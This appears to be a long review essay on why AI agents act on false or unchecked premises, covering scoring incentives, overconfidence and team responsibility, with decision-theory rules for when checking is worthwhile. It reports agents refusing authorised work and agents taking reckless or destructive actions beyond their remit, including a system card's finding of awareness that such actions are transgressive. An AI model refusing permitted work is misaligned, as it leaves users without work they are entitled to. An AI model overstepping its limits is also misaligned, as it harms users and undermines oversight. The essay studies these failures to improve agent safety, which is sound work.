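Suppose a correct guess scores 1 point, a wrong guess loses *L* points, and asking scores 0. An agent whose guess has probability *p* of being right gains on average by guessing only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points the threshold is 75%, so an agent that is 60% sure should ask, because guessing would lose it 0.6 points on average.

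Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this reasoning to explain why models make up answers. They compare models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing. They prove that when a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, abstaining is never the best response, however low the model's confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which grades a coding agent on whether its changes pass the project's tests.

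They also explain where the wrong answers come from. A model learns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from text that may mention each one only once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, they expect a model trained only on it to invent at least 20% of birthdays. This explanation matters less for agents, because their beliefs are often about records they can look up.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), how accuracy scores can discourage a fix for hallucinations. They had four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice each and abstain whenever the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

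Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian make a similar argument about agents. They use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed even when proceeding isn't justified, and they trace it to three sources:

- **Training.** Human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, and models learn to produce what raters prefer.
- **Benchmarks.** WebArena, a test of web tasks, compares the final state of a website with the expected one. An agent that spends steps on verification may run out of steps and get no credit. GAIA, a test for general assistants, grades only the final answer. Some graders of web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card.
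- **Product metrics.** Companies track how many tasks an agent completes and how many turns it takes, so an agent that asks questions looks worse even when it needs the answers.

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, has a serious scoring flaw that rewards doing nothing rather than acting without checking. An agent that gave only empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

These arguments show that agents have an incentive to guess, but not how much of their behaviour it causes. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model with and without credit for asking and compare them. The incentive also explains why agents don't ask questions better than it explains why they skip lookups. An agent that looks up a charge is more likely to issue the right refund, so a score based on the final result rewards the lookup unless steps are limited or penalised.

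### Agents that stop too often

Some agents regularly refuse authorised work, which suggests that scoring does not push all agents to go ahead. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran seven models through 144 simulated tasks in human resources and server administration. In 120 of these, the agent lacked an input, confirmation or approval that it needed. In the other 24, the user had explicitly supplied it. The table shows the results for three of the models, run without added safety instructions.

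| Model | Held back when something was missing | Acted when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 50.8% | 91.7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 69.2% | 25.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 61.7% | 29.2% |

Opus 4.6 held back in 62% of the tasks where it should have, but it also failed to carry out 17 of the 24 authorised tasks (71%). Its caution evidently had little to do with whether anything was missing. The percentages are rough with so few authorised tasks, but the contrast with Llama is large.

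Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe these as two opposite forms of compliance bias. That stretches their definition, because an incentive to proceed can't explain why an agent declines a task that the user has approved. A more likely reason is that developers also train models to be careful, and some models learned to be careful without learning when care is needed.

### Having the information without using it

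An agent can also go wrong when it already has the information it needs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using a grid world, a simple maze drawn in text. The agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid, reasons in writing, and moves up, down, left or right. The researchers know the agent's true position and the best move, so they can tell whether it misread the maze or read it correctly and moved badly. They recorded 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

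The researchers estimated what the model believed by training probes, which are small classifiers that read facts from a model's internal activations. Before the model reasoned, the probes were 100% accurate on whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and they placed the model within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. The researchers estimated what the model wanted from its moves, by giving each state of the maze a value *g* that made those moves as likely as possible.

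They then combined the two estimates. The belief-action gap *R* is the expected value of the best available move minus the expected value of the move that the agent made, where both averages use the probabilities from the probes:

*R* = max over *a′* of E[*g*(state after *a′*)] − E[*g*(state after the chosen move)]

If moving right has an expected value of 2 and the agent moves up, which has a value of 1.5, the gap is 0.5. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it reasoned. Yet the probes became less accurate after reasoning, placing the model within one cell only 60.8% of the time. So reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs without making its beliefs about the maze more accurate.

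The estimated values are rough, since they predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a separate maze with four rooms, a similar method predicted the agent's actual move 45% of the time but the best move 96% of the time. So the activations contained enough information to find the best move, though some of the difference may be because the model picks its moves partly at random.

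In three cases the agent walked into a wall, but when the researchers asked separately about that direction, the model correctly answered that a wall was there. This is a very small sample, and the model may have worked out the answer only when asked.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model stated its choice in writing, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model rarely changed its preferred move because it had corrected a fact. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with a change in whether its reports about the maze were correct.

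To test what controls the move, the researchers next gave the model the maze from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move. On average, it gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the move that went with that reasoning, and only 13 to 17% to the move it had originally made in the maze it was given. When the researchers added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, it switched every time if it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure.

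Editing the activations directly had much less effect. The researchers chose a location where the activations predicted how decided the model was, and edited them to try to steer it to a particular move. This worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random edit of the same size. Being able to read information from activations at one location therefore doesn't show that the information there controls what the model does.

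The transplant result suggests that if an agent with tools writes a sentence such as "this is the duplicate" early in its reasoning, that sentence could outweigh a record that shows otherwise. This extrapolates from one small model in one maze. Nothing in the maze was hidden, so the study also can't explain why agents fail to look things up.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a much larger model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internals "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. If so, reminding the model that an action breaks a rule may not help, because it already represents the action that way. This finding is about awareness that an action is forbidden, which is different from awareness that the belief behind it is false.

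### Being surer than the evidence allows

An agent that is nearly certain of a premise has little reason to check it, so overconfidence could explain many skipped checks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident models are during coding work. Three models each attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. At several points, a separate copy of the same model reviewed the work so far and estimated the probability of success.

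| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate 25% of the way through | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 75% | Estimate for the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2-Codex** | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models were far too optimistic about the finished work. Their estimates of success fell as the work went on, and Claude's ended up below its true success rate. But the estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so an agent that stopped when its estimate got low would have abandoned successful runs about as often as failing ones. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

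*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate, and suggests that this is because an agent committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. The coding results partly fit this explanation. In one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before any work began, because the solution depended on a detail it couldn't look up. After it was shown a plausible solution, its estimate was 82%, but the solution failed.

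But commitment can't be the whole explanation. The copies that made the estimates hadn't written the code, and Gemini's average estimate was 99% before any work began. GPT rated its own model's solutions above other models', while Gemini preferred GPT's, and both were overconfident no matter which model had written the solution.

Asking the model to look for bugs before estimating a solution's chance of success reduced the share of failed tasks with an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%. GPT's estimates, however, fell equally for good and bad solutions, so it became less confident but no better at telling which would fail.

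Telling a model the penalty for a mistake isn't enough to prevent overconfidence either. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues told four models how much credit they would get for abstaining, and the models abstained more as the credit rose. But when the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per mistake, all four still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

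A model may contain better information about its chances of success than it expresses. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla predicted whether three small models would succeed at command-line, database and Python tasks. Predictions based on the models' internal activations were more accurate than those based on features of their output. In such cases, a model is overconfident partly because it doesn't use information it already has.

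Training can narrow the gap between an agent's confidence and its results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the outcome of its run. In a simulated household, this reduced the agent's expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it worse at the tasks. The agent mostly learned which tasks it tended to fail, and was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A refund agent trained this way might learn that double-charge complaints are difficult without noticing that it has picked the wrong charge in a particular case.

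These agents all estimated their chance of success on a whole task or question. An agent can doubt it will finish a task and still be certain that a particular folder is safe to delete, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the beliefs behind a consequential action.

### Leaving the check to someone else

When several agents share a job, each can do its own part correctly while nobody checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

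The two targets can't both be met, so the agents had to choose how many sepsis cases to miss. In the test group, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, even if the program treats nobody unnecessarily.

Each team had a manager and eight coders, and each coder wrote one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

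Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the logs and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than a single agent. The researchers then added these behaviours one at a time to a statistical model to estimate how much of the gap they explained.

| What the comparison accounts for | Single agent's lead over a team |
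|---|---|
| **Nothing beyond the model used** | 24 points |
| **Whether anyone tested the program** | 18 points |
| **Also whether anyone noticed harm** | 17 points |
| **Also whether anyone tried to fix it** | 4 points |

Together, the three behaviours explain 84% of the gap. Most of the reduction in the gap came when the researchers added the last behaviour, so failing to act on a known problem may have mattered more than failing to test. However, the split depends on the order in which they added the behaviours, and the model that labelled the logs had access to the outcome of each run.

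The most reliable fix was for the manager to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to write safety requirements for everyone. Having a safety lead without the written requirements also helped, but less consistently. The requirements alone had a modest effect and didn't lead to more testing, so they probably just made each coder more cautious. A group chat and several forms of review, including reviews focused on safety, didn't reliably close the gap.

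Divided responsibility explained less of the gap in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Teams again did worse, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In both tasks the agents faced conflicting goals rather than a false premise. The tasks are still relevant because a coder who finishes one part and stops is relying on someone else to test the whole, usually without checking that anyone will.

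Agents are often right to stay within their assignment. The agent at PocketOS caused the damage by deciding to fix a problem nobody had asked it to fix. It was also working alone, so divided responsibility can't explain its mistake.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different and implies a different remedy.

| Explanation | What would support it | Remedy it implies |
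|---|---|---|
| **Scores reward guessing** | Copies of a model trained with credit for asking ask more often when something is missing | Give credit for justified pauses and penalise wrong actions |
| **Information goes unused** | The agent acts wrongly even with the decisive record in front of it | Make the action depend on the record, for instance with software that blocks the call |
| **Overconfidence** | The agent gives high probabilities to premises that are often false, and checks more when its confidence is lower | Train confidence against outcomes |
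| **Divided responsibility** | A model checks when it works alone but not in a team | Make one agent responsible for the whole result |

Researchers could test some of these explanations by stopping the shop's agent just before it refunds charge C2 without opening the record. They could ask one copy of the agent how likely C2 is to be a duplicate. If it answers 99% when only 80% of such charges are duplicates, overconfidence is probably part of the cause. If it answers 80% and would still issue the refund, it is accepting a known risk, which fits the incentive explanation better. Neither answer is conclusive, because a model's stated probability can differ from the one its choices imply. The researchers could also give another copy the record showing that C2 is valid. If that copy still refunds the charge, more lookups won't solve the problem.

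The existing tests suggest that different failures have different causes. Agents in SafeActBench failed mainly because they did not look for information, while agents in AgentAbstain often failed because they did not use information they had already found.

The causes may also be connected, because a score that never penalises wrong answers does nothing to make a model less confident. Better scoring might therefore reduce overconfidence too. But the score would also have to penalise unnecessary pauses, since rewarding pauses alone could make a model like Opus 4.6, which already declined most of the authorised tasks, even less useful.

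## When a check is worth its cost

Checks take time and money, so an agent shouldn't verify everything. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a rule for when a check is worthwhile. The rule depends on how likely the premise is to be true, what the agent gains by acting on it if it is true and loses if it is false, and how much time and money the check takes.

### Acting, doing nothing or checking first

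Suppose the premise is true with probability *p*. Acting gains *B* if the premise is true and loses *L* if it is false. The agent can also do nothing, which gains and loses nothing, or it can run a perfect check, which loses *c* whatever the result, and act only if the check confirms the premise.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| **Act now** | *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* |
| **Do nothing** | 0 |
| **Check first** | *pB* − *c* |

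Acting is better than doing nothing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

With *B* = 1, this is the threshold for guessing on a test that penalises wrong answers. The decision to skip the check has a different threshold. Checking and acting both earn *B* when the premise is true, so *B* cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the expected loss that the check would prevent, (1 − *p*)*L*, against its cost *c*. An agent that is ready to act should therefore skip the check only when

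*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

Checking must also be better than doing nothing, which requires *p* to be greater than *c*/*B*. Below that threshold, the premise is too unlikely to be true to be worth checking.

Suppose an agent can save $1 by deleting an old folder. There is a 98% chance that nobody needs the folder, and checking costs 10 cents. The table compares a folder that would cost $1,000 to lose with one that would cost $2.

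| | *L* = 1,000 | *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | −19.02 | 0.94 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 |
| **Check first** | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| **Confidence needed to act rather than do nothing** | 99.90% | 66.7% |
| **Confidence needed to skip the check** | 99.99% | 95% |

The agent should check before deleting the expensive folder but not the cheap one, where the check costs more than it saves. Even when an agent is sure enough to act without checking, checking first can be worth more. At 99.95% confidence, deleting the expensive folder without checking is worth about 50 cents on average, and checking first is worth 90 cents.

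Now suppose the agent's stated confidence is 99.995%, but it is right only 98% of the time. At its stated confidence, deleting the expensive folder without checking is worth an average of 95 cents and checking first is worth 90, so it skips the check. Over 100 such folders, it saves $98 and loses $2,000, whereas checking each one would have left it $88 ahead. The agent applied the rule correctly but underestimated its error rate, which was 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 20,000.

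### Why a check must be able to change the action

Free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance the information will change what the decision-maker does. The statistician I. J. Good proved this theorem in a 1967 note, and Frank Ramsey had sketched it in the 1920s. The philosopher Brian Skyrms discusses it in *The Value of Knowledge*.

A check is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. Suppose the agent will delete the $1,000 folder whatever the check shows. Its expected loss before the check is $20. After the check, the expected loss has a 98% chance of being zero and a 2% chance of being $1,000, which still averages $20. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, show that this holds for any fixed action. Software that scores checks by how much they lower the expected loss of an action it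 has already chosen will therefore never run one.

Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker will act sensibly on the result of a check, which agents don't always do. In most of the AgentAbstain failures where the reason to stop appeared during the run, a tool had already returned that reason. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) similarly found that agents can represent the value of their options without reliably using it to choose. More checks will help such an agent little until it acts on the results.

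The theorem also assumes that the check doesn't change the world. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with a comedy scene in which a man proves that his only match is dry by lighting it. An agent makes the same mistake if it issues a second refund to find out whether the first went through.

An agent can also waste effort on questions that reduce its uncertainty without affecting its choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that decides when to ask the user what a request means. REVOIR generates several weighted interpretations of the request, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much each answer would improve its action. It asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify the question. On ambiguous questions, with GPT-5.4-mini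 as the model, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. All the users were simulated, and REVOIR deals with what the user wants rather than whether a premise is true, but the same calculation applies to both.

The confidence threshold for skipping a check depends on *L*, so no single threshold suits both minor and serious mistakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule like REVOIR's with confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each of four tasks, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. The rule needed no tuning and consistently matched or beat the best threshold.

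### Waiting before an irreversible action

Sometimes an agent can learn what it needs by waiting. Suppose it finds a disk that costs $2 a day and seems unused. Deleting it today would save $60 by the end of the month. The agent is 98% sure that nobody needs the disk, and a mistake would cost $2,000. Deleting it now is worth 0.98 × $60 − 0.02 × $2,000, or $18.80, which is better than leaving it alone. But if the owner will answer a message tomorrow, waiting for the answer is worth 0.98 × $58, or $56.84.

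Waiting is better here because the deletion is permanent. If the hosting company could restore the disk for $5 at any time in the next 48 hours, deleting it today would be worth $58.70. In that case, the agent should delete the disk and restore it if the owner objects, provided nobody needs it in the meantime.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows when an investor should wait for more information, using the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. If the firm couldn't wait, it should build now. It should also build now if the factory cost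 less than $642, because the lost sales would then outweigh the benefit of waiting.

Environmental economists had developed a similar idea for decisions such as whether to clear a forest. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) shows that the two ideas are mathematically equivalent. Postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime, while the decision is still open. An agent that pauses for an hour without asking anyone or looking anything up gains nothing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay can itself do damage, as when warming continues while governments wait for better climate science. Similarly, when an agent finds a security hole in a live website, attackers may exploit it while the agent checks.

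*Metis AI* (2026) applies these ideas to AI and argues that systems built to maximise expected value commit too early to irreversible actions because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation. That is a fair criticism of an agent that compares only deleting the disk with keeping it forever. But as the disk example shows, expected value gives the right answer once the agent also considers asking and waiting until tomorrow.

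REVOIR's behavior fits this reasoning. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct an answer after receiving it, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections, while the other methods they compared on the same small model needed more. If a user can easily correct an action, an agent can find out what the user wants by acting.

### Imperfect checks and several premises

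Real checks can be wrong, because a record may be out of date or a search may miss a file. Suppose a check gives the right answer with probability *r*, whether the premise is true or false. After the check confirms the premise, the probability that it is true is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

For the $1,000 folder, a good result from a check that is right 90% of the time raises the probability from 98% to 99.77%. The agent needs 99.90% to act, so it should leave the folder alone without paying for the check. A good result from a check that is right 99% of the time raises the probability to 99.98%, and checking first is then worth 67 cents.

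So raising the stakes doesn't always make a check more worthwhile. With the 99% check, the best choice changes twice as *L* increases.

| Loss if the premise is false | Best choice |
|---|---|
| **Below about $5.50** | Act without checking |
| **About $5.50 to $4,350** | Check, and act if the result is good |
| **Above about $4,350** | Do nothing, without checking |

Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that imperfect checks generally follow this pattern, though the middle range disappears if *c* is too high. A perfect check is worthwhile however large the loss, as long as *c* is less than *pB*.

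Two weak checks can be worth running together when neither is worth running alone. If two 90% accurate checks both find that nobody needs the folder, the probability that this is true rises to 99.97%, which is enough to act. Running one check, then the other only if the first finds that nobody needs the folder, is worth about 41 cents after costs. This works only if the checks' errors are independent, so reading the same outdated record twice doesn't help.

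An action also becomes riskier as it depends on more premises. The refund of charge C2 depends on four facts. If each is independently 98% likely, the chance that all four are true is only 92%. If the loss is $2, a 10-cent check of any one fact isn't worth its cost, but one lookup that settles all four is. If the loss is $1,000, an agent that checks three of the facts and then acts still loses about $18 on average. This somewhat supports SafeActBench's strict rule about missing facts, at least for actions that could do serious harm.

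### Checking a memory according to the action

Wang, Wang and colleagues built these ideas into AMV-Guard, a program that decides whether an agent should recheck its saved notes before acting on them. In their example, a user supplied a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use it to send routine printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The note's age and source are the same in both cases, so a score based on the note alone isn't enough to decide whether to recheck it.

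AMV-Guard sits between the model and its tools, and looks only at consequential actions. For each one, it takes these steps:

1. It lists the action's premises. A language model proposes some, and rules based on the tools' requirements supply others.
2. It estimates the probability that each remembered claim is wrong from features such as its age, its source and any conflicting evidence. The model's stated confidence is only one of the inputs.
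3. It combines these probabilities with the loss from each kind of mistake, such as sending a message to the wrong person.
4. It calculates the value of every available check and runs the best one if the value is positive. If no single check is worthwhile, it looks for a useful pair.
5. It updates the probabilities and repeats the calculation. Once no further check is worthwhile, it allows the action if the risk is within set limits and otherwise declines. If a check shows that a premise is almost certainly false, the agent has to make a new plan.

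The main test used ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone's contacts, messages and settings. The researchers let an agent save notes, then changed some of the facts without telling it and recorded the first consequential action it proposed. In some cases they also made the checks unreliable or unavailable. The table shows results for 640 test cases, each run three times. The "fixed plan" method used the same probabilities and losses as AMV-Guard but didn't revise its choice of checks after seeing a result.

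| Method | Cases with a harmful action allowed | Average cost of checks | Cases with any action allowed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never check** | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| **Check everything** | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| **Fixed plan** | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| **AMV-Guard** | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

Checks cost 33.9% less under AMV-Guard than under the fixed plan, and both allowed every safe action that the agent first proposed. Checking everything was less safe than either because it set no limit on the risk that remained after an unreliable check. The two columns on allowed actions leave out cases where the agent had misunderstood the task or planned badly. When those cases are included, 7.0% of AMV-Guard's runs caused harm.

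AMV-Guard needed calibrated probabilities. With raw confidence scores instead, it ran no checks and allowed a harmful action in 65.8% of cases, like the agent that reported 99.995% confidence. In a development test, considering pairs of checks raised the share of safe actions that AMV-Guard allowed from 17% to 100%.

The savings and side effects varied by model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AMV-Guard cut the cost of checks by 58.9%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74.8% to 70.2%. The results also depend on the mix of test cases. Two-thirds of the proposed actions were harmful, probably far more than in ordinary work, and the test used the same kinds of hidden change as the training data.

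The evidence from outside ToolSandbox is weaker. On 100 AppWorld tasks, AMV-Guard's decision rule spent 21.3% less on checks than the fixed plan, but it allowed a harmful action in 7.9% of cases. It completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 30.5% for the fixed plan and 35.5% with no checks. With so few tasks, the differences between AMV-Guard and the fixed plan could be due to chance. This version treated each action as having one combined premise and one combined check, so the full program has not been tested in a second environment.

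AMV-Guard can't check a premise it failed to list. On unfamiliar kinds of data, it found 92% of the critical premises and allowed a harmful action in 15.2% of cases. The researchers haven't validated it on long sequences of checks or on premises that depend on one another in complicated ways. The simulations also leave out delayed harm and damage to reputation.

### When the probability and the loss are guesses

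The main objection to the rule is that an agent rarely knows *p* or *L*. It has to estimate both, and a wrong estimate can make a reckless action look carefully calculated.

Agents' estimates of *p* are often poor. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested whether models would withdraw their answers to short factual questions when allowed to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it got wrong, but also on 65% of those it got right. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 17% and 14%, so its decisions barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

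Estimating *L* is hard for a different reason. *L* is the loss if the premise is false, so the agent has to imagine being wrong. An agent that mistakenly believes a disk holds only test data may set *L* near zero, because losing test data would do little harm. The false belief then leads the agent to underestimate both the chance of a mistake and its consequences.

Models also make little use of *L* when told its value. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models from 2025 that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points, and the models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. The researchers then applied the threshold for them, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, all ten models' scores improved but stayed below zero, the score for never answering.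 Software can enforce the rule, but doing so doesn't correct an inaccurate *p*.

Developers can improve estimates of *p* with training and other calibration methods, but when a check is cheap and a mistake would be very expensive, a rough estimate is often enough to show that the agent should check. For the $1,000 folder, a 10-cent check is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 50, the check is worthwhile even if the estimate of *L* is almost 200 times too high. An agent has little basis for claiming an error rate below 1 in 10,000, because its developer would need about 30,000 similar cases without a mistake to show that with 95% confidence.

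This supports setting conservative defaults for whole classes of action, so that the agent doesn't have to estimate *p* and *L* each time. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes by how far they can be reversed. It argues that a better model or prompt can't lower the cost of reversing an action, and that only changes to the tools or the workflow can. An online shop might adopt defaults like these:

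| Class of action | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes nothing** | Looking up a charge | Go ahead |
| **Has an exact reverse** | Adding a tag to an order | Act, then confirm the result |
| **Can be put right at a cost** | Refunding a charge | Check every required premise first |
| **Can't be put right** | Deleting a record that has no backup | Check, then ask a person |

The defaults work best when each tool does one thing. A general command line can do anything from listing files to wiping a disk, and the same delete command may be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. Unless the software can determine which case applies, it has to treat the deletion as dangerous. The agent's belief that a folder is temporary shouldn't move the deletion into a safer class, since that belief is what needs checking.

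People can also set the numbers themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set the penalty for asking them a question, so someone who hates interruptions gets fewer. Wang, Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who sets losses by hand should document and audit them, because they determine whose losses count. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) instead trains a controller to compare the consequences of the available actions, which avoids setting *p* and *L* explicitly. But its results depended closely on how often the controller could overrule the agent, and somebody still has to decide that.

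A company can use its own records to work out how large a transaction must be to justify a check, without relying on the agent's claimed confidence. Suppose a shop finds that 2% of its agent's refunds are mistakes, that it seldom gets the money back, and that an employee's review costs $4 per refund. If the review catches every mistake, it is worth doing for refunds above $200, because 2% of $200 is $4.

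## Getting the model itself to check, ask or stop

Developers can try to make the model itself notice an unchecked premise. They can measure how sure it is, have it write down its assumptions, tell it to ask a person when several options look plausible, or train it to do these things unprompted. These methods are fairly easy to add to an existing agent, but they all depend on a model that may already have the facts wrong.

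### Writing beliefs down

The simplest method is to have the agent list an action's premises before acting and mark each one as observed or assumed. Before refunding charge C2, the shop's agent might write that C2 is for $49.99 (observed in the list of charges) and that C2 duplicates C1 (assumed, because the customer said so). Before it sends the refund, it then has to resolve each assumption by opening a record or asking someone.

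*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of written beliefs. Three GPT-4 agents had to find and defuse five bombs in a text game with five rooms. Each agent saw only its own room and kept only the last two rounds of history. Agents sometimes searched for bombs the team had already defused, or announced the colour sequence of a bomb they had never inspected.

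The researchers then had each agent keep a short written description of what it knew and update it after every observation. After inspecting bomb 1, for example, an agent changed its description of the bomb's sequence from "unknown" to "red". The share of actions that broke the game's rules fell from 28.2% to 13.9%, and the team finished in 12.3 rounds on average instead of 28.3. The agents also answered 97.2% of questions about their own knowledge correctly, up from 80.0%.

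The 50.7% measures false beliefs only indirectly, because it also covers errors such as trying to enter a room with no connecting hallway. Some of the improvement probably came from better memory, which matters less for current models because they can read much longer histories. Each condition had only three trials.

Another weakness of a written list is that the model fills it in. An agent that invents a billing confirmation can also mark it as observed, and the list won't reveal the error unless a person or program compares it with the log.

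### Auditing the reasoning before acting

A more recent method has the model look for faults in its own reasoning and repair them. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call their version SAVER. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons through the question four times, under instructions that favour different styles, such as starting from assumptions or from evidence.
2. The program selects two of the four attempts, favouring ones that reason in different ways.
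3. The model audits both for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, unjustified inferences and circular reasoning. For each fault, it records the step and what would count as fixing it.
4. It rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit until it finds no more faults, for up to ten rounds.
5. The program chooses the better of the two repaired attempts.

In one case, the model was asked how many people an arena seats. It estimated 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged this as an unjustified inference, and the repair replaced it with a number stated in a source.

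On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the audit found no faults in 81% of SAVER's final reasoning with a small Llama model, compared with 25% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But this comparison favours SAVER, because the researchers scored every method with the same kind of audit that SAVER uses for its repairs.

The answers themselves improved much less. SAVER got 43.7% exactly right, compared with 38.3% for step-by-step reasoning and 43.1% for a debate between several agents. With the repair step switched off, it got 44.0%, so the repairs made the reasoning look better without producing more correct answers. All the tests involved answering questions or judging claims, so they don't show whether an audit would stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

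### Measuring how sure the agent is

Developers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it for a probability, running it several times to see whether its answers agree, or training a probe on its internal activations. AUROC is a common measure of how well these estimates predict failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

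| Signal | AUROC in recent tests | Difficulty in using it before an action |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated probability, web research** | 0.85 at the last step, 0.60 halfway | It becomes informative only near the end |
| **Stated probability, finished coding work** | 0.51 to 0.58 | It barely separates good work from bad |
| **Agreement between eight runs, web research** | 0.75 to 0.85 for one of the better measures | The agent has to finish the task eight times |
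| **Internal probe, small coding models** | 0.65 to 0.84 | It needs the model's activations and past runs with known results |

The web research figures come from *Last Step Matters*, the coding figures from Kaddour and colleagues, and the probe figures from Mammen and colleagues. The tasks and models differ, so the table doesn't rank the signals. *Last Step Matters* did compare stated confidence with agreement on the same tasks, and stated confidence usually did better.

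Its score halfway through may be low because agents often abandon a line of search, so their confidence in it is weak evidence about the final answer. On one of the web research tests, agents explicitly changed direction in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. The researchers therefore recommend waiting for the final answer and starting again if confidence is low, but by then an agent may already have done something harmful, such as deleting a database.

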